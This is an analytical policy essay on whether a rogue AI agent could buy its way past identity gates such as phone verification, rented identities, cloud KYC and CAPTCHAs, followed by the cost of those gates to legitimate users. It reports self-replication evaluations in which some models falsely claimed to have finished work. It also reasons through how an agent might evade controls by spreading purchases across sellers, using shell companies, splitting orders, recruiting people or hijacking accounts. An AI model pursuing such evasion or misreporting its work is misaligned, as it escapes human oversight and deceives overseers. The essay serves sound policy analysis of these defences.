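A tenfold price rise cuts the number of agents the operation can run by a bit more than a third. A hundredfold rise cuts it by about six in seven, which still leaves 136 agents running. If the operation has to fund itself, the most it can pay depends on how much each agent earns. An agent that earns $1,600 a month can pay at most $140 for a set, while one that earns $20,000 can pay up to $18,540. No phone code or proxy costs nearly enough to stop the second agent. Only rented people approach the prices in the lower half of the table, and only if they have to be replaced often.

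Delay also costs money, because the agent would pay $48 a day for an idle GPU. The merchants in the Twitter study took up to three days to deliver 90% of their orders. Three idle days would cost $144, more than the $100 set, unless the agent could stop renting while it waited.

### Dishonest sellers and limited supply

The budget assumes that sellers deliver. Some don't, but cheating alone only raises the cost. If half the money went to accounts that never worked, a $100 set would cost $200, or about 14% of the GPU's cost.

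A seller could also report the customer, which is worse because one report might expose the whole operation. Most sellers have good reason to keep quiet, since their business is illegal or close to it, and those running automated shops see little more than an order and a payment. People who rent out their identities are more likely to talk. They may deal with the customer for months, and if arrested, they could offer prosecutors what they know. This objection is therefore stronger the more the agent depends on them.

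Supply is another difficulty, because these markets are sized for their current buyers. This hardly matters for cheap goods at the scale of the example. Ten thousand working phone codes a month would take about 48,000 attempts at a 21% success rate, and vendors listed 1.7 million verifications for Malaysia alone in December 2025. Supply is a bigger problem for KYC-checked identities. One thousand new ones a month is more than the entire stock of 871 that Oleksandr Didenko managed, and Christina Chapman's laptop farm used only 68. An agent buying at that rate would push up the price or run out of sellers.

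High prices, however, attract new sellers, and many gig workers say they already rent out accounts. An AI agent might also recruit people itself. Software that can chat with 25,000 people on dating apps in two weeks could presumably ask as many people to rent out their accounts. But any recruit could lead investigators to the operation. Even if each had only a 2% chance of doing so, a figure chosen for illustration, at least one of 1,000 recruits almost certainly would.

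### Accounts that fail together

Platforms can close accounts in groups, as Twitter did in 2013. A fleet of agents is especially exposed to this, because copies of the same model are likely to behave alike.

An agent can lower its risk of losing every account at once by buying from several sellers. Suppose each seller has a 10% chance of being discovered in a given month, again an invented figure. An agent that relies on one seller has a 10% chance of losing all its accounts that month. If it splits its purchases evenly among ten independent sellers, it still loses a tenth of its accounts in an average month, but it almost never loses them all, so it can usually keep earning and buy replacements.

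But the sellers are probably not independent. As with Twitter accounts and residential proxies, ten brands may share a supplier, and a customer can't easily tell. This is a stronger objection than the one about cheating, because a bigger budget doesn't fix it.

### Money and records

An agent could earn or steal cryptocurrency and hold it without opening an account, but many companies want payment from a card or bank account, and converting cryptocurrency into ordinary money usually requires a KYC check.

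Helpers also sell a way around that. In the North Korean cases, they kept between 1% and 14% of what the workers earned. At the same rates, getting $1.46 million a month to the computing providers would cost between about $15,000 and $240,000. At the upper end, moving the money would cost more than twice as much as the identities. This is only a rough estimate, because the helpers' fees also paid for hosting laptops and lending names. Whoever holds the money could also steal it, and police could freeze it.

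A gate can help even after a customer has passed it, because it leaves a record, such as a document image, a payment, an IP address or the time of a sign-up. Suppose each purchase has a 0.1% chance of leaving a trail that investigators can follow back to the whole operation. A buyer who makes 1,000 purchases in a month then has a 63% chance of being found (1 − 0.999^1000).

Records help only if somebody notices the harm and then checks them, and many trails will end at a person whose name the seller stole. The threat of prison deters human buyers but has no obvious counterpart for software. An agent that expected to be shut down might still avoid leaving a trail, but nobody knows how it would weigh that risk. People who rent out or sell identities can still be prosecuted and imprisoned, whoever the customer is.

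### Hijacked accounts and machines

This assumes the agent opens or buys accounts. It could instead take over an account whose owner has already passed the checks, which would bypass sign-up gates.

Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that Google saw more buyers looking for AI-related accounts in 2026 and more sellers advertising them, while the average advertised price more than doubled. In one campaign, an attacker who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems used an AI chatbot and a group of agents to collect thousands of credentials in under six hours. The agents searched for weaknesses, gathered the credentials and fixed technical problems without manual help. On a separate server, Google found more than 23,800 stored secrets, including keys for cloud platforms and AI services.

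Google suspected that a person with financial motives ran that first campaign, so it was a case of misuse rather than of a rogue agent. But it shows that AI systems can already do much of the work such a campaign requires.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, was a victim of this kind of theft. An attacker found one of its agents exposed on the internet, got it to reveal a key to a model provider's service, and used the key for about three weeks. METR valued the stolen credits at about $600,000, which would pay for the example fleet's GPUs for 12 days. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts the cost to victims of hijacked cloud and model access at hundreds of thousands of dollars.

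A stolen key to an AI service lets the thief use the provider's model on the provider's machines. An agent trying to run its own copy would instead need a stolen cloud account or a hijacked computer, which it would lose when the owner noticed. An extortion group's use of a stolen Claude key also lasted three weeks, so access in both cases fell a little short of the month assumed in the budget. Cases that haven't come to light may last longer.

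Account theft strengthens the argument for spending on security before identity checks. The US Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, told the government that good cybersecurity practice would work better than customer identification in the cloud. The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* (November 2026) adds that nobody has rigorously tested heavier penalties, better-funded enforcement and improved security as alternatives to KYC. Both organisations generally oppose regulation, but their argument has merit for hijacked accounts, because an identity check at sign-up does nothing about a key stolen afterwards. Monitoring how an account is used might help.

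### KYC for computing power

An agent can do without a social media account, but it needs computers to run on. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) gives the best-developed proposal for an identity gate on computing. It would require cloud companies to verify the identity and ownership of customers who use very large amounts of computing, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government.

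Under the proposal, providers would count the calculations each customer buys. They already bill by the chip-hour, so they can work this out without looking at the customer's data. Egan and Heim suggest an initial threshold of roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. Providers would warn customers at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off any who reached it without completing the checks. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, because most customers use far less or far more than the threshold.

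They worry mainly about Chinese military access and the training of dangerous models, but in a footnote they also imagine a rogue AI that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more computing power to copy itself, and they say providers should make sure customers are legitimate legal entities. A shell company is a legal entity, so this check would stop an agent with no company but not an agent that had bought one.

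Egan and Heim propose that providers ask for the company's directors and beneficial owners, the purpose of the work, and proof of where its money came from if that is unclear. Providers would then monitor whether usage matched the stated purpose. So few customers need this much computing that officials could investigate them individually. Large orders already get some attention, because contracts worth tens of millions of dollars usually involve a sales team, and the provider wants to know that it will be paid.

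The example fleet would cost about $17.5 million a year, so a single annual contract would fall in that range. The agent could avoid the sales team by renting smaller pieces from several companies. Training a large model is hard to split up because it works best on thousands of closely connected chips, but 1,000 agents that each need one GPU can run in many places. At $2 per GPU per hour, the fleet would also take nearly three years to spend $50 million, or less time on chips that do more work per dollar. The 2023 proposal also deliberately excludes inference, which means running an existing model. It would therefore hinder a rogue agent that wants to train a successor much more than one that only wants to keep running.

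Banks have long faced a similar problem to order splitting. When American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, customers broke their deposits into smaller ones, a practice called structuring, which Congress made a crime. To catch split orders, Egan and Heim suggest that providers compare customer records. Because competition law may limit what rival companies can share, they propose private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. This would catch a customer who used the same name at two providers, but not one who used a different rented name at each.

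Banking also suggests that a rule does little until somebody enforces it. Regulators hardly enforced the American reporting law from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Then the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and reporting rose sharply. (So did customers' efforts to avoid it.)

The opposing view is that computing power is already too widely available for these controls to work. Many small companies rent out powerful machines with little or no identity check, shops sell gaming GPUs over the counter, and a country that wanted the business could keep its rules loose. A rogue agent would only need to find some sellers who don't check who is buying.

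That is a strong argument that gates wouldn't eliminate a rogue agent, but a weaker one that they would make no difference. Relatively few companies own the large, closely connected clusters, and an agent restricted to scattered small machines would be at a heavy disadvantage against AI developers and governments with far more chips. Running more copies would help it do more work, but would also generate more traffic, payments and complaints for investigators to follow.

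### What the rules require

The United States has been trying to write a general know-your-customer (KYC) rule for cloud computing since January 2021, when President Trump ordered one to counter foreign hacking. The Commerce Department (2024) proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers* (2024), providers would also be responsible for their foreign resellers and have to report work that could train a large AI model capable of helping hackers. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

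The proposed rule would have been poorly suited to rogue agents in any case, because its detailed checks applied to foreign customers and an agent with a rented American identity would not have looked foreign.

Export controls have since moved faster. For years the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports, advised that renting out computing power was not an export. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS of a bill to change this, estimates that the computing power China reportedly rents could increase its total access by at least 60% in 2026. That rental was largely lawful, but it shows how much computing power a determined customer can obtain without owning a chip.

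The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) described it as still moving through Congress on 30 July. A separate Federal Register rule from January allowed some chip exports to China if the recipient used "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

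BIS then acted without waiting for the bill. Its new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this a significant exception to the bureau's earlier advice. It also notes that BIS had backed the bill, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. That could be grounds for a legal challenge.

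The rule does bring KYC into data centres. BIS expects chip suppliers to obtain records of a foreign data centre's customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the problem before shipping. But the checks are meant to find customers connected to a listed country, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule doesn't require anyone to check whether a person is in charge of the customer.

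The threshold is also high. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts it at the capacity of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, in one data centre or several linked ones. Renting that many at $2 an hour each would cost about $1.1 million a month. The example fleet of 1,000 GPUs would exceed the threshold if it were in one place, but only a customer tied to a listed country would trigger the licence requirement. A shell company registered elsewhere and controlled by a rogue agent would not obviously be covered, however many chips it rented.

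Other governments have started to track the hardware. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. The disclosures would help officials find large stocks of chips but wouldn't identify the people renting them.

### What AI systems have managed in tests

In 2023, the obvious reason to doubt that a rogue AI agent could buy its way past identity gates was that agents weren't competent enough to buy anything. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) tested four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude on 12 tasks related to surviving and copying themselves without human help. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often failed to open accounts with services such as email providers, so the researchers supplied accounts for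 most tasks. In one run, the human overseer ended the browsing session when a CAPTCHA appeared, and the agent tried other approaches but failed.

The results were different two years later, when AISI's 2025 paper *RepliBench* divided self-replication into 20 groups of tasks, including signing up for a cloud account with simulated email and SMS verification. The best of the seven models tested had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 groups, and on nine when given only the hardest versions of the tasks. Models were good at using computing providers' websites, choosing suitable machines and sending cryptocurrency.

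All the models failed the KYC test, which required a generated selfie and a matching photograph on an invented identity document, good enough to fool a simple checking system. Some drew crude cards. AISI concluded that models would face significant barriers to the financial system "without human enablers". That qualification matters because the identity market sells human enablers, and an agent that pays a real person to pass the check doesn't need to forge a face. AISI also expected models to get substantially better at forging as image generators improved.

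AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, tracks 11 of these evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at setting up copies on new machines and keeping them running. So models were already strongest at the stages where they would meet identity gates, although KYC was an exception in the earlier test.

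AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because its tasks were simplified and a real agent would have to complete many steps in a row undetected. But the scores may be too low. In the *RepliBench* tests, some models noticed they were in a simulation and refused to continue, and others claimed to have finished work they hadn't started. The models tested are now more than a year old, and newer ones can pass many kinds of CAPTCHA unaided. Neither set of tests measured whether a model could negotiate with a dishonest seller or manage a nervous identity renter for six months.

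### Incidents in 2026

The few relevant incidents of 2026 provide little evidence about whether an agent could buy its way through identity gates, because no agent needed to in any of them. In AISI's July test, the agent that attacked a public software project made its own fake identities, so whatever sign-up checks it met did not stop it. The thousands of fraudulent accounts in the Anthropic case belonged to companies run by people.

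In the third case, Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue* reports that Spain's data protection agency received its first notification of a breach allegedly carried out by an AI agent. The agent looked for vulnerabilities, logged in, and could then change personal data and open invoices. It got in through security flaws and didn't have to pass a sign-up gate. Biometric Update describes the agent as rogue, but its account doesn't rule out that a person told it to attack.

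## What identity gates cost legitimate users

Most people who face an identity gate are legitimate users. They solve the puzzle, hand over a phone number or passport, or give up, rather than buy a way past it.

### Time spent on CAPTCHAs

For *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues paid 1,400 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs. Clicking reCAPTCHA's "I'm not a robot" box took 3 to 5 seconds on average. Distorted text took 9 to 15 seconds, reCAPTCHA's picture grids 15 to 26, hCaptcha 18 to 32 and Arkose Labs' picture games 18 to 43.

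Half of the 1,000 people in the main study thought they were testing sign-up forms. They took about 27% longer on average to solve the CAPTCHAs than those who knew what the study was about, so earlier studies that asked people to solve puzzles may have underestimated the time. Solving took about 0.09 seconds longer for each year of age, which makes a 70-year-old about 4.5 seconds slower than a 20-year-old.

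A second study, *Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023), timed users of a real website without telling them. For 13 months in 2022 and 2023, a school at the University of California, Irvine, put reCAPTCHA v2 on its pages for opening accounts and resetting passwords. 3,625 people completed 9,141 checks, averaging 3.53 seconds each. Google doesn't reveal who had to do a picture puzzle, so the researchers assumed that the fastest 80% had only clicked the box. On that assumption, a click took 1.85 seconds and a picture puzzle 10.3. These figures are probably low for the general public, because most of the users were young students close to the university's servers.

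The same paper estimates that people have spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA. The total combines five years of the distorted-text version at 9.8 seconds per check (497 million hours) and nine years of v2 at 3.53 seconds (322 million). Both parts assume a constant 100 million checks a day, a figure from a 2010 help page. The true total could be several times higher, since more than 13 million websites used reCAPTCHA by 2023. Google's lawyers refused the researchers' request for data.

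"Dazed & Confused" values the time users have spent on reCAPTCHAv2 at $6.1 billion, using a US minimum wage of $7.50. The federal minimum is actually $7.25, which gives $5.9 billion. The paper's claim that Google may have made $888 billion from tracking cookies is much weaker, because it counts every check as a new cookie worth $2.70, even when the same person returned the next day.

For one person the loss is small. Somebody who meets one average reCAPTCHA every day loses about 21 minutes a year.

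In a follow-up to the Mechanical Turk study, 174 of the 574 people who started (30%) quit before the end. People filling in sign-up forms were more than twice as likely to quit as those who only solved CAPTCHAs, and nearly half of those who quit the forms left before solving the first CAPTCHA. This doesn't mean a website would lose 30% of its customers. The participants faced ten CAPTCHAs for small pay, and no group did the forms without CAPTCHAs, so some may have quit because the forms were dull. Doubling the pay halved the quitting rate on the forms but raised it by half among people who only solved CAPTCHAs, so the results for individual groups, with about 100 people each, may be unreliable.

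### The user's bill and the attacker's

If 1,000 ordinary users each spend 10 seconds on a CAPTCHA, together they lose 2.8 hours, worth about $28 at $10 an hour. An attacker who needed 1,000 solutions in 2010 might have paid $1, the lowest market price that year. In July 2026, three services that had advertised human solving charged $1.45 to $5 per thousand.

The next table uses measured times, still at $10 an hour.

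| CAPTCHA | Average seconds | Hours per thousand | Users' cost per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v2, click only, students | 1.85 | 0.5 | $5 |
| reCAPTCHA v2, all checks, students | 3.53 | 1.0 | $10 |
| reCAPTCHA v2, pictures, students | 10.3 | 2.9 | $29 |
| Distorted text, paid participants | 9–15 | 2.5–4.3 | $25–$43 |
| hCaptcha, paid participants | 18–32 | 5.0–8.9 | $50–$89 |

The average reCAPTCHA check costs users collectively two to seven times what it costs the attacker. The ratio is between about 6 and 20 for picture puzzles, and for a simple click the costs may be about equal. The original comparison of $28 to $1 therefore overstates the ratio for the most common check but is about right for a picture puzzle at the lower end of today's prices.

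The gap comes mostly from wages. A paid solver takes about as long on a puzzle as anyone else but earns very little, so the solution is cheap. If an ordinary user's hour were worth $1 instead of $10, a thousand average reCAPTCHA checks would cost users about $1 of their time, which is less than the attacker pays.

The comparison also leaves out how many people are on each side. A site with 99 real visitors for every attacker gives the visitors 99 times as many puzzles, so their total cost is far higher than the table suggests. The comparison doesn't count people who gave up or couldn't pass, the benefit of preventing attacks by making them unprofitable, or the attacker's other expenses, such as phone codes and proxies.

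### People who can't get through

Over 800 million people, about one in ten, have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's *Global Progress in Identification*, which uses surveys from 2024. The number was just over a billion in 2017. More than half of those without ID are children whose births nobody registered. About 80% of adults in sub-Saharan Africa have ID, but in nine countries there, fewer than 70% do. In 12 developing economies, women are less likely than men to have ID, and the gap is largest in Niger, at 20 percentage points.

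Lacking ID can also keep people from passing a phone check. About 41% of adults without ID say they can't buy a SIM card. If that share held everywhere, at most about 160 million adults would be affected, since fewer than half of the 800 million people without ID are adults. SIM registration laws therefore keep some honest people from getting a phone number, while a farm can buy cards abroad. Honest people without papers also fail document checks, which someone renting another person's identity can pass.

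CAPTCHAs are particularly hard for blind people, who can't see the puzzle. A 2009 experiment by Bigham and Cavender, summarised by Searles and colleagues, found that blind participants took 50.9 seconds on average, while sighted participants took 9.9 seconds on distorted text. People solved audio CAPTCHAs, the usual alternative to pictures, only 39–43% of the time. In 2017 a program called unCaptcha solved reCAPTCHA's audio version 85% of the time in about five seconds, so audio puzzles were easier for the software than for the people in the 2009 experiment. These figures are old, however, and the two tests used different puzzles.

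Sharing an internet address can also get somebody blocked. Internet providers began running out of addresses in the early 2010s, and many now put hundreds or thousands of customers behind a single address, an arrangement called carrier-grade NAT. The customers don't choose this and usually don't know about it. Carrier-grade NAT is most common in Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia, because North American and European organisations received most of the large blocks of addresses decades ago.

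In *One IP address, many users* (October 2025), Giotsas and Fayed trained software to recognise shared addresses, then compared how they and other addresses were treated at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites. On average, Cloudflare's scoring system labelled 7% of requests from shared addresses as bots, compared with 13.1% from other addresses. Yet Cloudflare's customers imposed rate limits, which restrict how many requests an address may make, on shared addresses three times as often. A thousand people browsing normally from one address will exceed a limit set for a single household.

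Giotsas and Fayed say Cloudflare's own bot detection doesn't share this bias and that its customers' rules cause the difference. Cloudflare sells bot detection, so it has an interest in this finding. The direction of the effect is still plausible, and each limit affects everyone behind the address.

CAPTCHA errors can have the same result. In 2010, some forums would blacklist an IP address after five failures. Mechanical Turk participants got reCAPTCHA's pictures wrong about 19% of the time, and at that rate honest people sharing an address would reach five failures after about 26 puzzles. A family might take months to attempt that many, but a thousand customers behind one address could do it in minutes.

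### Identity documents in a supplier's files

A site that asks for a passport has to store the image, at least briefly, or pay another company to. On 3 October 2025 Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, disclosed that an attacker had broken into the systems of a company that handled its customer support. In *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025), Discord says the attacker wanted to extort money from it and may have seen photographs of government IDs belonging to about 70,000 users. The attacker may also have obtained names, email and IP addresses, messages to support staff and the last four digits of payment cards.

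The supplier, 5CA, had used the ID photographs to review age appeals, so the people exposed were those who had disputed a decision about their age and sent in ID.

The hackers claimed to have more than 2 million ID photographs, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. Some users may have had more than one photograph exposed, but that can't explain the gap, because 70,000 users would need nearly 30 each. Extortionists have reason to exaggerate and Discord has reason to give a low number, but Discord at least had to defend its figure to regulators. In February 2026 a second identity-check supplier, Persona, came under scrutiny over its work for Discord (Fortune, 2026).

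Leaks of this kind also give forgers material, and every service that collects documents is another place to steal them from. A stolen photo of an ID can remain useful for years, since few people replace a passport after a copy leaks.

### South Korea's real-name rule

From 2007 to 2012, South Korea applied an identity gate to a large part of its public internet. Parliament acted after several widely reported cases of anonymous posters exposing or abusing people online. *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* (Lee, 2012) reported that some celebrities had killed themselves, allegedly because of malicious comments.

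The rule required large sites to verify people's identities before letting them post, and to keep the record until six months after the post came down. Users did not have to display their names. The government expected people to behave better if they knew the police or a victim could find them. Most sites paid credit-rating agencies to check identities using a name, resident registration number, phone number or credit card. The rule first covered portals and video sites with 300,000 daily users and news sites with 200,000. In 2009 the threshold dropped to 100,000 for every kind of site, and the number of sites covered rose from 37 to 153. Blogs and social networks were exempt.

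The country's communications regulator found that malicious comments had fallen by only 0.9%, according to Poynter (2012). A separate comparison of comments on two websites from 2005 to 2010, also described by Poynter, found significantly less abusive behaviour overall but no significant change in how any particular user behaved. One possible explanation is that some abusive people stopped posting while those who stayed carried on as before.

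Other people stopped posting as well. *An empirical analysis of the effect of the real-name system* (2010), a Korean study of internet bulletin boards, found fewer posts, comments and participants, and more deletions, after the real-name rule took effect. It concluded that the rule had somewhat discouraged people from writing.

Hackers also targeted the personal data that the sites stored. They broke into Cyworld and Nate, two large Korean services, and took real names, phone numbers, email addresses, passwords and resident registration numbers. Some of the data was reportedly encrypted. Dan Cooper, a privacy lawyer at Covington, argued that the real-name law made the breach worse.

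Three people who had been unable to comment anonymously on YouTube and two Korean news sites took the rule to the Constitutional Court, as did Media Today, an online newspaper. On 23 August 2012 the court struck it down unanimously. It accepted that the aim was legitimate, but illegal posts had not fallen sharply and users had moved to foreign sites, which put Korean companies at a disadvantage, according to a translated press report posted to an ICANN mailing list. (Some coverage said the court had found prior restraint. In the English translation, the Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2* (2023), the judges reject the censorship argument, because the check didn't depend on what a post said.)

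In December 2022, the court upheld a narrower version by five votes to four, allowing identity checks on public institutions' own message boards (Choi, *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*).

The Korean case tested whether identification improves manners, which is a different problem from stopping account farms. It is relevant to other gates because of how people responded. Anyone who disliked the check could use a foreign site, and those who stayed had their details stored and in some cases stolen.

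### Lawful software and small developers

Identity gates block some software that is acting legally for someone who authorised it. Good figures on this are hard to find. The closest is the 2% of classified CAPTCHA-solving requests that looked benign or grey in 2023. That undercounts lawful software, because developers who respect the CAPTCHA and give up don't appear in a solving service's logs.

A CAPTCHA tests whether a human is present, which is the wrong test for an AI agent acting on someone's behalf. If a person tells an agent to renew a parking permit, the council needs to know whether the agent has that person's permission. The agent can stop and ask the person to solve the CAPTCHA each time, which removes much of the point of having an agent, or its developer can buy solutions from the same services that supply spammers. Honest developers whose agents identify themselves as software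 are the easiest to block.

KYC checks have a fixed cost, which takes up a larger share of a small customer's budget. If a company's paperwork takes ten hours at $50 an hour (invented figures), the $500 is half the monthly computing bill of a start-up that spends $1,000, but only 0.03% of the $1.46 million spent by the 1,000-agent operation in the previous section. This is a good reason for Egan and Heim's very high threshold for checking cloud customers, which would exempt nearly every small developer. Fraud also leads to stricter checks on honest newcomers, such as the start-ups and students who faced them at Anthropic after the distillation campaigns.

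### The case for keeping gates

Searles and colleagues conclude from their campus study that reCAPTCHA v2 offers no real security and that websites should drop it, citing a list of successful attacks. Defenders of gates can reply that such a list reveals little about people who never attacked because it wasn't worth the money. Those people buy no solutions, so studies of solving services don't count them.

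Defenders mainly argue that most abuse is cheap and done in bulk, so a small cost per account prevents much of it. There is decent evidence for the first half of that argument. Most of the CAPTCHA-solving requests recorded in 2023 were for spam and scams, largely bulk account creation, and a few dozen merchants typically supplied a tenth or more of the accounts that Twitter suspended for spam. Neither finding measures how much abuse the gates prevented, and bulk abuse looks larger when measured by accounts than by money lost.

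Users also suffer when spam gets in, and their loss can be much larger than the spammer's gain. By the 2010 estimate, a spam account earned about a tenth of a cent from 100 messages. If each recipient spends two seconds deleting a message (an invented figure), those messages waste 200 seconds in total.

That saving can be compared with the time a gate takes. Suppose nine real people sign up for each spam account attempted, and the CAPTCHA deters half of the attempts. Then 18 real people solve a CAPTCHA for every spam account prevented. At the campus average of 3.53 seconds, they spend 64 seconds in total, and preventing the account saves 200, so the gate is worth having. If they all had to do a picture puzzle, they would spend 185 seconds, leaving a gain of only 15. With 99 real people per attempt, even the average check would take about 700 seconds for every 200 saved. If a good spam filter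 hides 90% of the messages, the gate saves only 20 seconds per account prevented, less than the 64 spent in the first example.

So the defence is strongest for quick checks on sites under heavy attack, and weak for slow puzzles on quiet sites.

Many sites try to improve these odds by showing puzzles only to visitors who look suspicious. Most people then pass without noticing, and the puzzles go to those who look unusual, such as people behind shared addresses or with little browsing history. In the campus study, about 38% of first-year students' checks seem to have involved pictures, compared with 13% for final-year students. The study inferred these shares from solving times and doesn't explain the difference. Unfamiliar browsers may be part of the reason, though first-years could also have been slower at solving the checks.
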